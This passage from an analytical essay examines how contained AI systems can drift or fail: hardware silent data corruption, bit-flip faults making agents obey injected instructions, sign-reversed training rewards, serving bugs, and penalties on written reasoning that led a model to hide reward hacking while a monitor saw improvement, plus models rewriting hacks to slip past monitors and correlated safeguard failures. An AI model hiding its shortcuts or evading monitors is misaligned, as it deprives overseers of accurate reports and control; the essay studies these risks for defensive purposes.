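Meta and ByteDance counted different things, although this rate looks similar to Meta's. Meta counted only corruption that interrupted training. ByteDance also counted corruption that caused no visible failure, and would have missed 15 of its 18 incidents if it had looked only for failed runs. Meta had one interruption per roughly 3.5 million GPU-hours, and ByteDance had one visible failure per 12 million. This comparison is rough because the hardware and workloads also differed.

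The detection system relies partly on checksums. Suppose a GPU multiplies two small tables of numbers, A and B:

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), A × B = (19 22; 43 50)

The rows of the answer add up to 41 and 93. Adding up the rows of B first, which gives 11 and 15, and then multiplying by A must give the same totals:

1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41

3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

If a faulty GPU returned 23 instead of 22, the first row would add up to 42 and the mismatch would reveal the error. The system also compares the results of calculations that training already performs twice. If a result looks wrong, the system repeats or cross-checks the calculation, where possible while the GPU would otherwise be idle.

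All this slowed training by only 0.86%, partly because the system ran the checksums on a sample of the calculations. Lei and colleagues found one more faulty GPU by other means and could not rule out others, so 18 incidents is a minimum. Incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second, as the company removed the faulty GPUs.

Meta's later experience also suggests that a few faulty machines cause most of the problems. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job on about 32,000 GPUs in which numerical errors or silent corruption caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, but each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million.

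### Faults that appear with age

Cosmic rays seem to cause few of these incidents. Lei and colleagues could reproduce every confirmed incident on the GPU responsible, which suggests lasting damage in particular chips. The time between errors on the same GPU ranged from seconds to days.

An operator might hope to find such chips by testing them before use. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs, also at ByteDance, and found that this would catch only a minority of cases:

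| When the corruption first appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In tests before deployment | 25% |
| Within two months of deployment | 25% |
| Within six months | 10% |
| Around a year after deployment | 40% |

They attribute the pattern to wear. Intensive computation gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits, and once a GPU starts making errors, it usually makes more over time.

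A faulty GPU can pass its tests. Some defects occasionally affect certain operations on certain ranges of numbers. Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times on one faulty GPU with identical settings, and only one run went wrong. The manufacturer's diagnostic tests, which take hours, identified two of eight faulty machines, while the ByteDance system identified all eight. Those machines had passed strict tests before entering service, so they were unusually hard cases. Another GPU passed every test after a restart but corrupted data again a month later.

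ECC gave little warning either. Zheng and colleagues found no relationship between the errors it recorded and the silent corruption, and they ruled out memory as the source of their cases. Lei and colleagues did find one memory fault, in which a single bit flipped after a GPU stored a number and before it read the number back. ECC should have corrected that error but did not react.

These findings undermine the assumption that a contained system stays the same as it runs. A company could leave its drug-design model, instructions and network restrictions unchanged after approving them, and the machine running the model could still start to compute differently a year later.

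### Models trained on faulty machines

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption. Using real faulty machines made the experiment more realistic than one with simulated faults. They paired each machine with a healthy one and trained the same model on both, using settings under which healthy machines produce bit-for-bit identical results, so any difference within a pair had to come from the faulty hardware.

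The first test compared each faulty machine's individual calculations with the correct results, which were copied to the faulty machine after each block so that errors could not build up. Three of the machines made no errors in this test. The worst one got about 2.9% of the values wrong in one type of calculation, and most of the others got far fewer wrong. But individual errors could be huge, and on one machine some values were off by trillions of times the correct value.

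The next comparison concerned the gradient, the set of adjustments that training works out for the weights at each step. For each machine, the researchers calculated

relative error = size of (faulty gradient − correct gradient) / size of correct gradient

The largest error at any step was 5.1%, and on 12 of the 15 machines the error never exceeded 2%. Training can usually tolerate noise of this size.

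Finally, they let the errors accumulate. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, stayed almost the same as on the healthy machines, but the weights drifted steadily away from those of the healthy copies. One machine made no errors for about 450 steps, and then its model quickly began to drift too. Most of the models drifted at a similar pace, however many errors their machines made. Apparently, an error only has to change the weights slightly, and further training then widens the difference.

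Hardware faults can change a model's weights without making the model worse. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing 7-billion-parameter model on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The versions trained on most of the faulty machines were about as accurate as the version trained on a healthy machine. Their answers differed from that version's no more than when a healthy machine trained the model on the same examples in a different order. Most of the drift therefore resembles the ordinary variation between training runs.

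In the exception, the model trained on one faulty machine answered none of one set of questions correctly, while the healthy version answered about 91% correctly. The faulty machine's training loss had jumped near the end of the run, too late for the model to recover. Models trained on some other machines had similar jumps earlier and recovered. Ma and colleagues saw no such jumps when they trained models from scratch, but they note that their models may have been too small or the runs too short. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, which also used real faulty hardware, finds that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training is to begin with.

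A ruined model is more a financial loss than a danger, because nobody is likely to deploy a drug-design model that gets every answer wrong. A model that still works well but has lost some of its restraint would be more dangerous. Ma and colleagues measured accuracy, not restraint, so their experiment does not show how often a model loses restraint this way. Developers may notice the loss, because they normally test a model's behaviour after training.

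The training loss would be a poor substitute for such tests. When Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of a model's internal values by up to 10%, the loss initially differed by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. Xia and colleagues simulated faults in different parts of small language models. Faults in the attention calculations, which determine how heavily the model weighs each earlier word, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest lasting differences. Some other faults caused a large jump in the loss that soon faded. The simulated faults corrupted 100,000 values in every affected step, which is much harsher than real faults, so they are better evidence of where a model is vulnerable than of how much damage to expect.

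### Agents with a corrupted weight

A fault that appears after testing is harder to catch. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, October 2026) reports on 6,814 runs in which three openly available models acted as agents. In more than 4,300 of them, software simulated a fault by flipping two bits in one randomly chosen model weight before the run began. The wrong weight stayed in place for the whole run, so it could affect every step the agent took.

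The 218 tasks came from three existing tests. In the first, agents control devices in a home. In the second, they do ordinary jobs, but the material they read contains hidden instructions from an attacker (prompt injection). The third tests whether agents take a seriously harmful action when they have the opportunity.

Most faults did little damage. In the home-control test, the main model's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%. Some agents repeated one word or symbol until they reached their output limit, and never recovered. Others issued a malformed command but still completed the task in up to about a quarter of these cases, for instance by noticing that nothing had happened and correcting the command.

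Software can detect failures like these fairly easily. Other faults left an agent's language fluent and its commands valid but made it misread a number, change a transaction without justification or report a problem to the wrong person. A domain restriction does not protect against this kind of error. If a drug-design system reports a toxic molecule as harmless because of a corrupted weight, it is still doing drug design, and its answer is still in the right format.

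The effects on safety were mixed:

| Model | Harmful actions, no fault | Harmful actions, with fault | Hidden instructions succeeded, no fault | Hidden instructions succeeded, with fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33.3% | 42.2% | 32.7% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6% | 3.4% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 5.6% | 4.5% | 51.3% | 49.7% |

Harmful actions became more common in one model and slightly less common in the other two. Agents' behavior also varies from run to run without any fault, and Rubey and colleagues say that more rigorous statistical analysis is needed to separate that variation from the effect of the faults. They tested only one kind of fault on a limited set of models and tasks.

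The harmful-action figures may come from small samples. Every percentage for runs without a fault is a multiple of one-eighteenth, as it would be with 18 runs per model. If there were 18, the increase from 33.3% to 42.2% amounts to fewer than two extra harmful runs out of 18, which could easily be chance. The table is therefore weak evidence that random faults make agents more harmful in general.

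Averages can also hide the effect of a particular fault. Rubey and colleagues repeated the whole prompt-injection test with one fault that had caused Qwen3.6-27B to follow hidden instructions. The attacks' success rate rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% in tasks set in the workplace chat program Slack. The agent's success rate at its proper tasks rose slightly, from 56% to 58%.

The researchers chose this fault because it had already caused a failure, so the result shows that such faults exist but not how common they are. Random faults barely changed the average success of attacks, so either harmful faults must be rare or other faults must offset them by making agents harder to trick.

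This is still the closest experimental support for Yampolskiy's idea. Changing one weight out of 27 billion made a model less safe without making it less competent, so an operator who checked only the quality of its work would have seen nothing wrong. But the effect was far from the complete reversal he imagined. The model already followed nearly a third of the hidden instructions before the fault, which made an existing weakness worse.

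### How likely such a fault is in practice

Rubey and colleagues flipped two bits because common forms of ECC can correct only one. Altenbernd and colleagues note that ECC can usually detect two wrong bits even though it cannot repair them. On a machine where ECC works properly, this fault would normally raise an alarm. The experiment shows what could happen if a corrupted weight went unnoticed, but it gives little evidence of how often that happens.

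Most of the faults at ByteDance were of a different kind, in which the stored numbers were correct but the GPU calculated with them incorrectly. Such an error may affect only one answer, although a defective GPU can repeat it. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) simulated both kinds of fault in three language models. Faults did the most damage while a model was reading its prompt or producing the first piece of its answer, because everything it wrote afterwards depended on those steps.

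Operators can remove a corrupted weight by loading a clean copy of the model. Drexler's rule that every task should start from the same saved state would therefore limit how long such a fault lasts, if operators reload the weights as well as clear the system's memory of earlier tasks. Reloading would not fix a worn-out chip, which would produce the same errors with the fresh copy.

The danger also depends on how developers restrict the model's domain. A random bit flip contains no information about chemistry or computer networks, so it is very unlikely to give a model facts that its developers kept out of the training data. If a general model is instructed to stay within drug design, a fault could let it leave that domain just by weakening its tendency to obey. The risk is probably intermediate for a model whose developers suppressed its knowledge after training, since the knowledge may still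 be there for a fault to uncover. The experiments on faulty hardware did not compare these designs, but this reasoning suggests that leaving knowledge out is safer than telling a model not to use it.

### Faults in the monitor or the barrier

A hardware fault could also affect the software that contains a model, but the evidence for this is much less direct. Rubey and colleagues kept the agents' tools and surrounding software free of faults, and Ma and colleagues studied training, where there was no monitor or barrier to fail.

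If the monitor is a language model, the results for agents probably apply to it too. Most faults would make little difference, some would make it produce obvious nonsense, and a few might leave it fluent but more likely to approve a dangerous action. OpenAI's Control Room halts the models if it goes down, but a safeguard like this would not help if the monitor kept running and wrongly reported no problems. Running the monitor on the same GPU as the model it monitors would add to the risk, because one defective chip could corrupt both.

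The barrier is usually conventional software, such as a program that allows or blocks network connections, and it runs on ordinary processors, which can also corrupt data silently. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites an earlier study that tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of defective processors, very roughly one per thousand machines. Zheng and colleagues also occasionally traced corruption in training to ordinary processors.

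A hardware fault can disrupt the bookkeeping that conventional software depends on. In one reported case, a faulty GPU made a mistake in a simple calculation meant to keep a position within the bounds of a table. The program then tried to read data from outside the table and crashed. A similar error in a barrier could block a permitted connection or allow a forbidden one, depending on which value it changed.

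Yampolskiy's scenario of a single flipped bit is more realistic in a barrier than in a model, because a program may well record whether the drug-design system can use the purchasing account as a single yes or no. A random fault is extremely unlikely to flip that record, and ECC memory would normally correct it if one did. A processor that wrongly evaluates the rule is harder to guard against, because the stored record would still be correct. The company can avoid both problems by not connecting the system to a purchasing account, which leaves no permission for a fault to affect.

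## Software mistakes that changed a model or weakened its monitoring

A software mistake can affect every machine that runs the code, whereas a hardware fault usually affects one machine at unpredictable moments. During training, a software mistake can also push a model in one direction over millions of examples. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of mistakes that would matter to anyone relying on a contained specialist. Google has measured how a penalty on a model's written reasoning can hide bad behaviour.

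### A training run with the sign reversed

In 2019 OpenAI was training GPT-2 to continue passages of text in a style that people preferred. Human labellers chose the best of four continuations, and the software turned their choices into a reward. It also subtracted a penalty if the model drifted too far from its original language. In simplified form, training maximised

reward − β × drift

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

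*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that a reorganisation of the code reversed the sign of the reward. Such a bug would usually produce incoherent text, which is easy to spot. But this one also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the model stayed fluent. That outcome makes sense if the software reversed the whole formula and, separately, the penalty inside it:

−(reward + β × drift) = −reward − β × drift

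The two reversals of the penalty cancelled out, so the model still had to write natural English but was rewarded for whatever people liked least. OpenAI had told its labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model quickly learned to write only that.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. The labellers had no way to stop the run. OpenAI suggested giving them something like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to halt the production line.

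Developers can test for a sign error before training by checking that a good answer scores higher than a bad one. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a more thorough test, in which researchers looked for ways to cheat their own draft reward. They found three, including a fluent answer that contained no computation but still got full marks. They also set conditions that stop a run automatically, for instance if responses grow to more than twice their usual length. A fluent model trained on a reversed reward might not trigger that condition, so testing before training is better protection.

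A similar error could break the assumption that a model lacks the knowledge its developers left out. For example, Glarou and Jaggi used extra steps to suppress medical knowledge. If a bug reversed the sign of those steps, the model would learn from the documents the filter was meant to keep from it. In a drug-design system, a reversed penalty for toxicity would be dangerous even if the system never left its domain, and isolating it from the internet would not correct the error.

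### Faults that masked one another

Anthropic's mistakes did not change any model's weights. They were in the serving software, which passes users' requests to a model and turns its output into text. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults that overlapped that summer:

| Fault | Began | Effect | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 4 September |
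| Output corruption | 25 August | Unlikely text occasionally appeared, such as Thai characters in an English answer | 2 September |
| Token selection | 25 or 26 August | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next token | 4 September, with further changes on 12 September |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread work among servers, which unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Some users were affected much more than others because the software tended to keep sending a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server.

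Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, about three weeks into the routing fault, and deployed a fix 30 days after the fault began. Its benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases had all missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the mix of symptoms across platforms looked random.

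An earlier workaround had hidden the cause of the token-selection fault for months. Engineers added it in December 2024, when Anthropic found that its software for TPUs, Google's AI chips, occasionally dropped the most probable token. They later traced the problem to a rounding mismatch between steps that used 16-bit numbers and steps that used 32-bit numbers. For example, probabilities of 0.401 and 0.400 differ in 32 bits but both round to about 0.4004 in 16 bits, so two steps could rank the same tokens differently.

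In August 2025 the engineers corrected the rounding and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been masking a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The bug sometimes caused a fast method for finding the most probable tokens to return completely wrong results, though only for certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests. Switching on the debugging tools could also change the bug's behaviour.

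Similar faults would break the assumption that a contained system stays the same while it runs. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* proposes giving the public a version of a model without the hazardous parts. If a routing fault sent 0.8% of the public's requests to the full model, tests of the public version would not reveal the fault. A user whose messages kept going to the same server might get the full model for a whole conversation.

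A token-selection fault could do more harm in a monitor than in a chatbot. If the software drops the most probable word, a chatbot may correct the error in its next sentence. A monitor that answers only "block" or "allow" gives the opposite verdict, and it produces no further text that could correct the error.

### A penalty on the model's written reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run in which the grader could see the model's written reasoning, so openly discussing a shortcut could lower the model's reward. Such shortcuts are a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The run did not contribute to any production model.

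Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report's results. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google stopped showing the reasoning to the grader, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention hacking less.

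A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of its reasoning. OpenAI had warned in March 2025 that strong supervision of a model's reasoning can teach it to hide its intent while still misbehaving.

To see what this does to a monitor, suppose that the model initially took 100 shortcuts in a batch of work, and that the number grew by 26%:

| | Start of training | End of training |
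|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A monitor that caught every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning would show a fall from 89 to 80, and its operators would conclude that the model was improving. The real number is uncertain because the 26% refers to features associated with hacking, not confirmed cases. But the example shows that the assumption that a monitor will detect problems in time can fail even when the monitor works perfectly.

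Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the Claude Mythos Preview model, argues that a model gets little benefit from step-by-step reasoning about a subject unless it writes that reasoning down. A drug-design agent planning a complicated escape would therefore probably leave traces in its written reasoning, but it might skip a toxicity check without leaving any, because that takes very little planning.

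Keeping the penalty away from the reasoning may not fully solve the problem. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports small experiments in which researchers penalised a model for mentioning a form of cheating in its final output, and the model stopped mentioning it in its reasoning too. Developers may also not know how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, but nobody knew when Google released it because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist.

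### Similar errors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have mistakenly exposed the reasoning of released models to pressure from training rewards. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let the code that assigns rewards read the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error was confined to office work, tasks that use a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It had also affected the training of the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

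Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it affected the model's ability to keep secrets. In a test of whether models can carry out a hidden side task, the success rate with long written reasoning rose from roughly 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than those models, so the error may not have contributed to the increase. Anthropic also found other errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It judged that they posed no significant safety risk at this level of capability but reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

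Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points to an earlier, separate error in Opus 4.6 that exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples. Redwood argues that a person who checked 100 random samples would probably have caught the 8% error, but would have had much more trouble with the smaller one. The arithmetic supports this:

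chance of finding an 8% error = 1 − 0.92^100 ≈ 99.98%

chance of finding a 0.01% error = 1 − 0.9999^100 ≈ 1%

Finding the smaller error with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 samples, and the person checking also has to know that the reasoning should not be there. Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a sample and checks whether the score changes. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable process could have been built in a couple of person-weeks, which is very little compared with the effort of training a leading model.

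In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning away from this kind of pressure. OpenAI later scanned its past training runs with an automatic detector and found that some graders had read the reasoning, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The lack of a known error is therefore weak evidence that a developer hasn't made one, unless someone has searched for it.

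### How small faults add up

OpenAI concluded that its accidental grading had probably done little damage. The graders' scores did not differ measurably when they could read the reasoning, and a measure of how easily a monitor could follow the reasoning stayed fairly constant. Redwood mostly agreed, but explained how an effect too small to measure could still matter.

The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of those episodes, and the grader marked it down each time. The share of all episodes affected would be

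1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

or about 1 in 67,000. (Redwood's post gives a figure ten times as large, apparently by a slip.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while every general measure stayed the same. Training runs are so large that even this tiny share might be enough.

Redwood estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that OpenAI's models had learned to suppress such warning signs. OpenAI's experiments are somewhat reassuring because in most of them, the company applied the pressure to more samples than the accident had affected, and the models' reasoning still did not change substantially. But those experiments measured other properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and the pressure might affect rare admissions differently.

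Fixing a bug does not necessarily end its effect. OpenAI trains some models partly on the outputs of earlier ones, so a later model may inherit a habit of silence from a model the bug affected.

Small losses can also add up across ordinary updates. Suppose a company tests its drug-design assistant with 500 out-of-scope requests, and the assistant declines about 80% of them. The score would typically vary by about 1.8 percentage points by chance, so an update that makes the assistant one point worse will usually pass. After five such updates, the assistant could be five points worse even though no version looked clearly worse than the one before it. Comparing each version with the one the company first approved would make the decline much easier to see.

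A fault that affects few requests is just as hard to find this way. Anthropic's routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests, which would be about four of those 500. Even if the assistant had handled all four wrongly, the result would have been within normal variation.

### What testing, staged release and proofs can catch

Anthropic checked Mythos Preview's training tasks before using them and fixed many flaws, but some problematic tasks still got through. It also tested its training monitor on realistic examples of reward hacking, and the monitor reliably flagged about 90% of them. Researchers then let Mythos Preview rewrite the examples up to 50 times, showing it the monitor's reasoning between rounds. After the rewriting, about 40% of the tested hacks fell below the threshold for a severe alert.

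Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically adversarial because it does not train its models against the monitor. The test would be more realistic if an error let the monitor's verdicts affect the reward, since a model in reinforcement learning repeatedly tries to get a better score.

A staged release, in which a company gives a new version to a small group first, works best for catching faults that are frequent and obvious from the start. It helps much less when a fault becomes serious only after a later change elsewhere, as Anthropic's routing fault did. Anthropic has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems customers use, and has added a test for unexpected characters.

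AI reviewers may catch some mistakes before release. After a later fault in Claude Code, Anthropic ran its AI code reviewer on the changes that caused it. InfoQ (2026) reports that, when given enough of the surrounding code, Claude Opus 4.7 found a caching bug that Opus 4.6 missed. Because the test used changes already known to be faulty, it does not show how often the reviewer would raise false alarms about sound ones.

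Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, can cover cases too rare for spot checks. In principle, engineers could prove that the code assigning rewards never reads the model's reasoning, ruling out even an error that affects one sample in 10,000. But a proof about source code normally holds only if the compiler translates the code correctly. The code that exposed Anthropic's compiler bug returned correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on TPUs, so a proof of that code could have been valid while users still received bad answers. Engineers would have to verify the compiler too, and even then silent data corruption could make a chip execute correct instructions wrongly.

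A proof that code meets its specification also does not show that the specification is right. If the specification reversed the sign of the reward, a verified program would train the model to produce the worst text it could. Even with a correct specification, the proof does not show what a model will learn from the reward. Google's penalty, for example, reduced talk of hacking in the model's reasoning but did not stop the hacking.

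## Repeated use, layered safeguards and the passage of time

A software bug, a worn-out chip or an undiscovered gap in a barrier may be very unlikely to cause a breach in any one use. But a laboratory might use its drug-design assistant thousands of times a year, and the chance of at least one breach grows with each use. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, concluded that confinement of an advanced AI will eventually fail, and that people should therefore use such a system only a limited number of times.

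### A limited number of uses

Turchin compares AI confinement with a nuclear power plant. The plant's operators keep the chain reaction at a steady, useful level rather than trying to control an unlimited one, and they have several layers of defence in case it starts to grow. No plant has ever exploded like a nuclear bomb, and Turchin notes that Chernobyl lacked some of the usual layers, including a containment building. He wants developers to hold an AI's intelligence at a steady level too, where the AI is useful but cannot yet break out of its container.

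Even then, he expects every use to carry some risk. If the chance of a breach is p in each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one breach in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody has measured p, the chance of a breach per use, for a contained AI, so any figure is only an illustration. If p is 0.001, the chance of a breach is 9.5% after 100 uses and 63% after 1,000. Turchin gives the example of a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a tragic error per use, which has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 uses without one. He concludes that safety does not have to be perfect if people need only a few answers.

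One way to run a powerful system less often is to ask it for a tool instead of an answer. Turchin suggests having it write a narrow program that searches for life-extending drugs, so that the powerful system runs only once. People could inspect the program before using it, but any flaw they missed would affect every later search.

A limit on uses also requires a way to count them. Turchin counts each question to a question-answering system as a use, and each turn of the wheel by a self-driving car. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took tens of thousands of actions in one weekend. If each action carried a 1 in 10,000 risk of a breach, the chance of at least one breach would reach 63% after 10,000 actions. A limit on uses therefore suits a system that returns a list of molecules much better than an agent that runs a laboratory.

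The formula can also exaggerate the risk. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that small risks tend to accumulate unless they are perfectly correlated. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a barrier has a gap the system would find on its first attempt, and otherwise the barrier has no gap. The total risk after 1,000 uses is still 0.1%. Real barriers are probably in between, with gaps that exist from the start but take many attempts to find.

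### Several safeguards at once

Operators can reduce the risk per use by combining safeguards. Suppose a drug-design system has a network barrier, a monitor and a check on its output. Each fails once in 100 uses, and a breach happens only if all three fail together. If the failures are independent, the chance of a breach is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or once in a million uses. Over 1,000 uses the total risk is about 0.1%, the threshold that Clymer and colleagues gave as an example for a safety case.

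Suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that defeats all three. That cause occurs in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of uses. The remaining failures coincide by chance in 0.009^3, or about 0.0000007, of uses. All three safeguards therefore fail together about once in 1,000 uses, and the risk over 1,000 uses is back to 63%. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely reduce that risk.

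Engineers call this common-cause failure. Turchin notes that the pools of spent fuel at Fukushima were inside the reactor buildings, so the meltdown affected them too. The beta factor is the fraction of failures that have a shared cause, which is one-tenth in the example. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default way to model such failures in industrial standards such as IEC 61508.

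Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the idea to AI systems that audit other AI systems. If k auditors share components with the system they audit, the chance that a fault escapes them all is

γ + (1 − γ) × q^k

where γ is the chance that a shared weakness hides the fault from everyone, and q is the chance that any one auditor misses it independently. Adding auditors shrinks only the second term, so the risk never falls below γ.

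This can make a less reliable safeguard the better choice. Suppose a company already has a monitor that misses 1% of breaches. If it adds a second monitor that also misses 1%, and the first monitor misses half of those same breaches, the two together would miss about 0.5%. Adding instead a cruder check that misses 10%, independently of the first monitor, would bring the figure down to 0.1%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) likewise recommends that researchers often favour techniques that fail under different conditions over techniques that fail less often. It compares seven ways of making AI safe and tentatively concludes that the three cheapest and easiest to adopt share almost all their weaknesses.

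Developing safeguards separately does not guarantee that they will fail independently. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than expected by chance. Later theorists attributed this to some inputs being hard for all programmers to handle correctly.

Language models also tend to fail on the same cases. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested how well models work out what their teammates are thinking. It calculated that the difficulty of some cases would by itself make copies of a model fail together 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Using different models removes the shared errors specific to one model, but not those caused by hard cases.

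The problem may get worse as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make especially similar mistakes. A company that upgrades both its specialist and its monitor could therefore make each more accurate while increasing the share of errors they have in common.

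Looking inside the models does not remove the overlap in their errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) studied 15 open-weight models using probes, which read a model's internal activity instead of its answers. Probes reduced the share of false claims on which models wrongly agreed from 13.3% to 9.1%. This reduction came from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers.

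Safeguards that use simpler equipment may be more independent. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes a dedicated safety system for ATLAS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider, that can shut down equipment without relying on the routine control software. A laboratory could similarly put a physical limit on how much of a chemical its equipment can dispense. That limit would work even if the drug-design model and its monitor made the same mistake.

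All these calculations treat failures as accidents. Turchin reports that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to multiplying many small probabilities in this way. A system skilled enough to defeat one safeguard may well be able to defeat the others or find a way around them all. The system's own skill would then be the common cause of the failures. Leaving out the skills such a system would need to escape could help more than adding another barrier that the same skills might defeat.

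### What a clean record proves

Operators cannot observe p directly, so they have to infer it from experience. After 1,000 uses without a breach, the highest value of p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%. A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of uses. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when nobody in a drug trial has suffered a particular side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its discussion in medical journals to 1975.

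The 0.3% is an upper limit, and the true risk may be zero. But if it were 0.3%, the system would have a 95% chance of a breach in its next 1,000 uses. To support a claim that breaches happen less than once in a million uses, the operators would need about three million uses without one. Turchin mentions the space shuttle, which failed on its 25th flight. The 24 successful flights before that were compatible with a failure rate of nearly 12%.

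The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed any breach. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked, how many patients took part and for how long. If a monitor notices only half of all breaches, 1,000 apparently clean uses are consistent with a p of about 0.6%. The automatic check in *ScopeBench* did worse, missing more than half of the violations. Test length also matters, because a thousand short tests on new machines provide little evidence about faults that appear after a year.

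Some requests are also riskier than others. If each has its own probability of failure, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

and a few unusual requests may account for most of it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while language models in use answer billions a day. A small test may easily include none of the dangerous ones.

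They therefore estimated how likely each test request was to produce bad behaviour, even if it had not yet done so, and extrapolated from the riskiest. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. This method gets much more information from a test than counting failures does. But it assumes that later requests resemble those in the test, which becomes less likely as people find new uses for a system.

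### When the risk per use changes

In practice, p changes over time. The table below starts with p = 0.001 and shows the chance of at least one breach under three invented patterns:

| What happens to p | After 100 uses | After 500 uses | After 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| It halves after every 100 uses | 9.5% | 18% | 18% |
| It stays the same | 9.5% | 39% | 63% |
| It doubles after every 100 uses | 9.5% | 96% | Almost 100% |

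In the first pattern, the total risk stays at about 18% however long the system runs. Eventual failure is therefore not mathematically certain, although Turchin's conclusion might suggest that it is. It becomes certain if p stays constant, rises, or falls too slowly.

Repairs can lower p. For example, ByteDance had fewer incidents of silent data corruption after it removed faulty chips. But an accident may also reveal that engineers had underestimated the danger. In 2008, an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. Sakharov reports that the flow was substantially greater than an earlier safety analysis had assumed for the worst credible accident. The engineers then revised the analysis and the protections.

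Other changes raise p. Mateusz asked how stable a Bounded AI would be, but left the question open. He distinguished internal causes of instability, such as learning or self-modification, from external ones, such as a changed setting or alterations made by people. The risk can grow even when nobody changes anything. For example, OpenAI's agents left messages for one another, so later attempts could start from what earlier ones had discovered.

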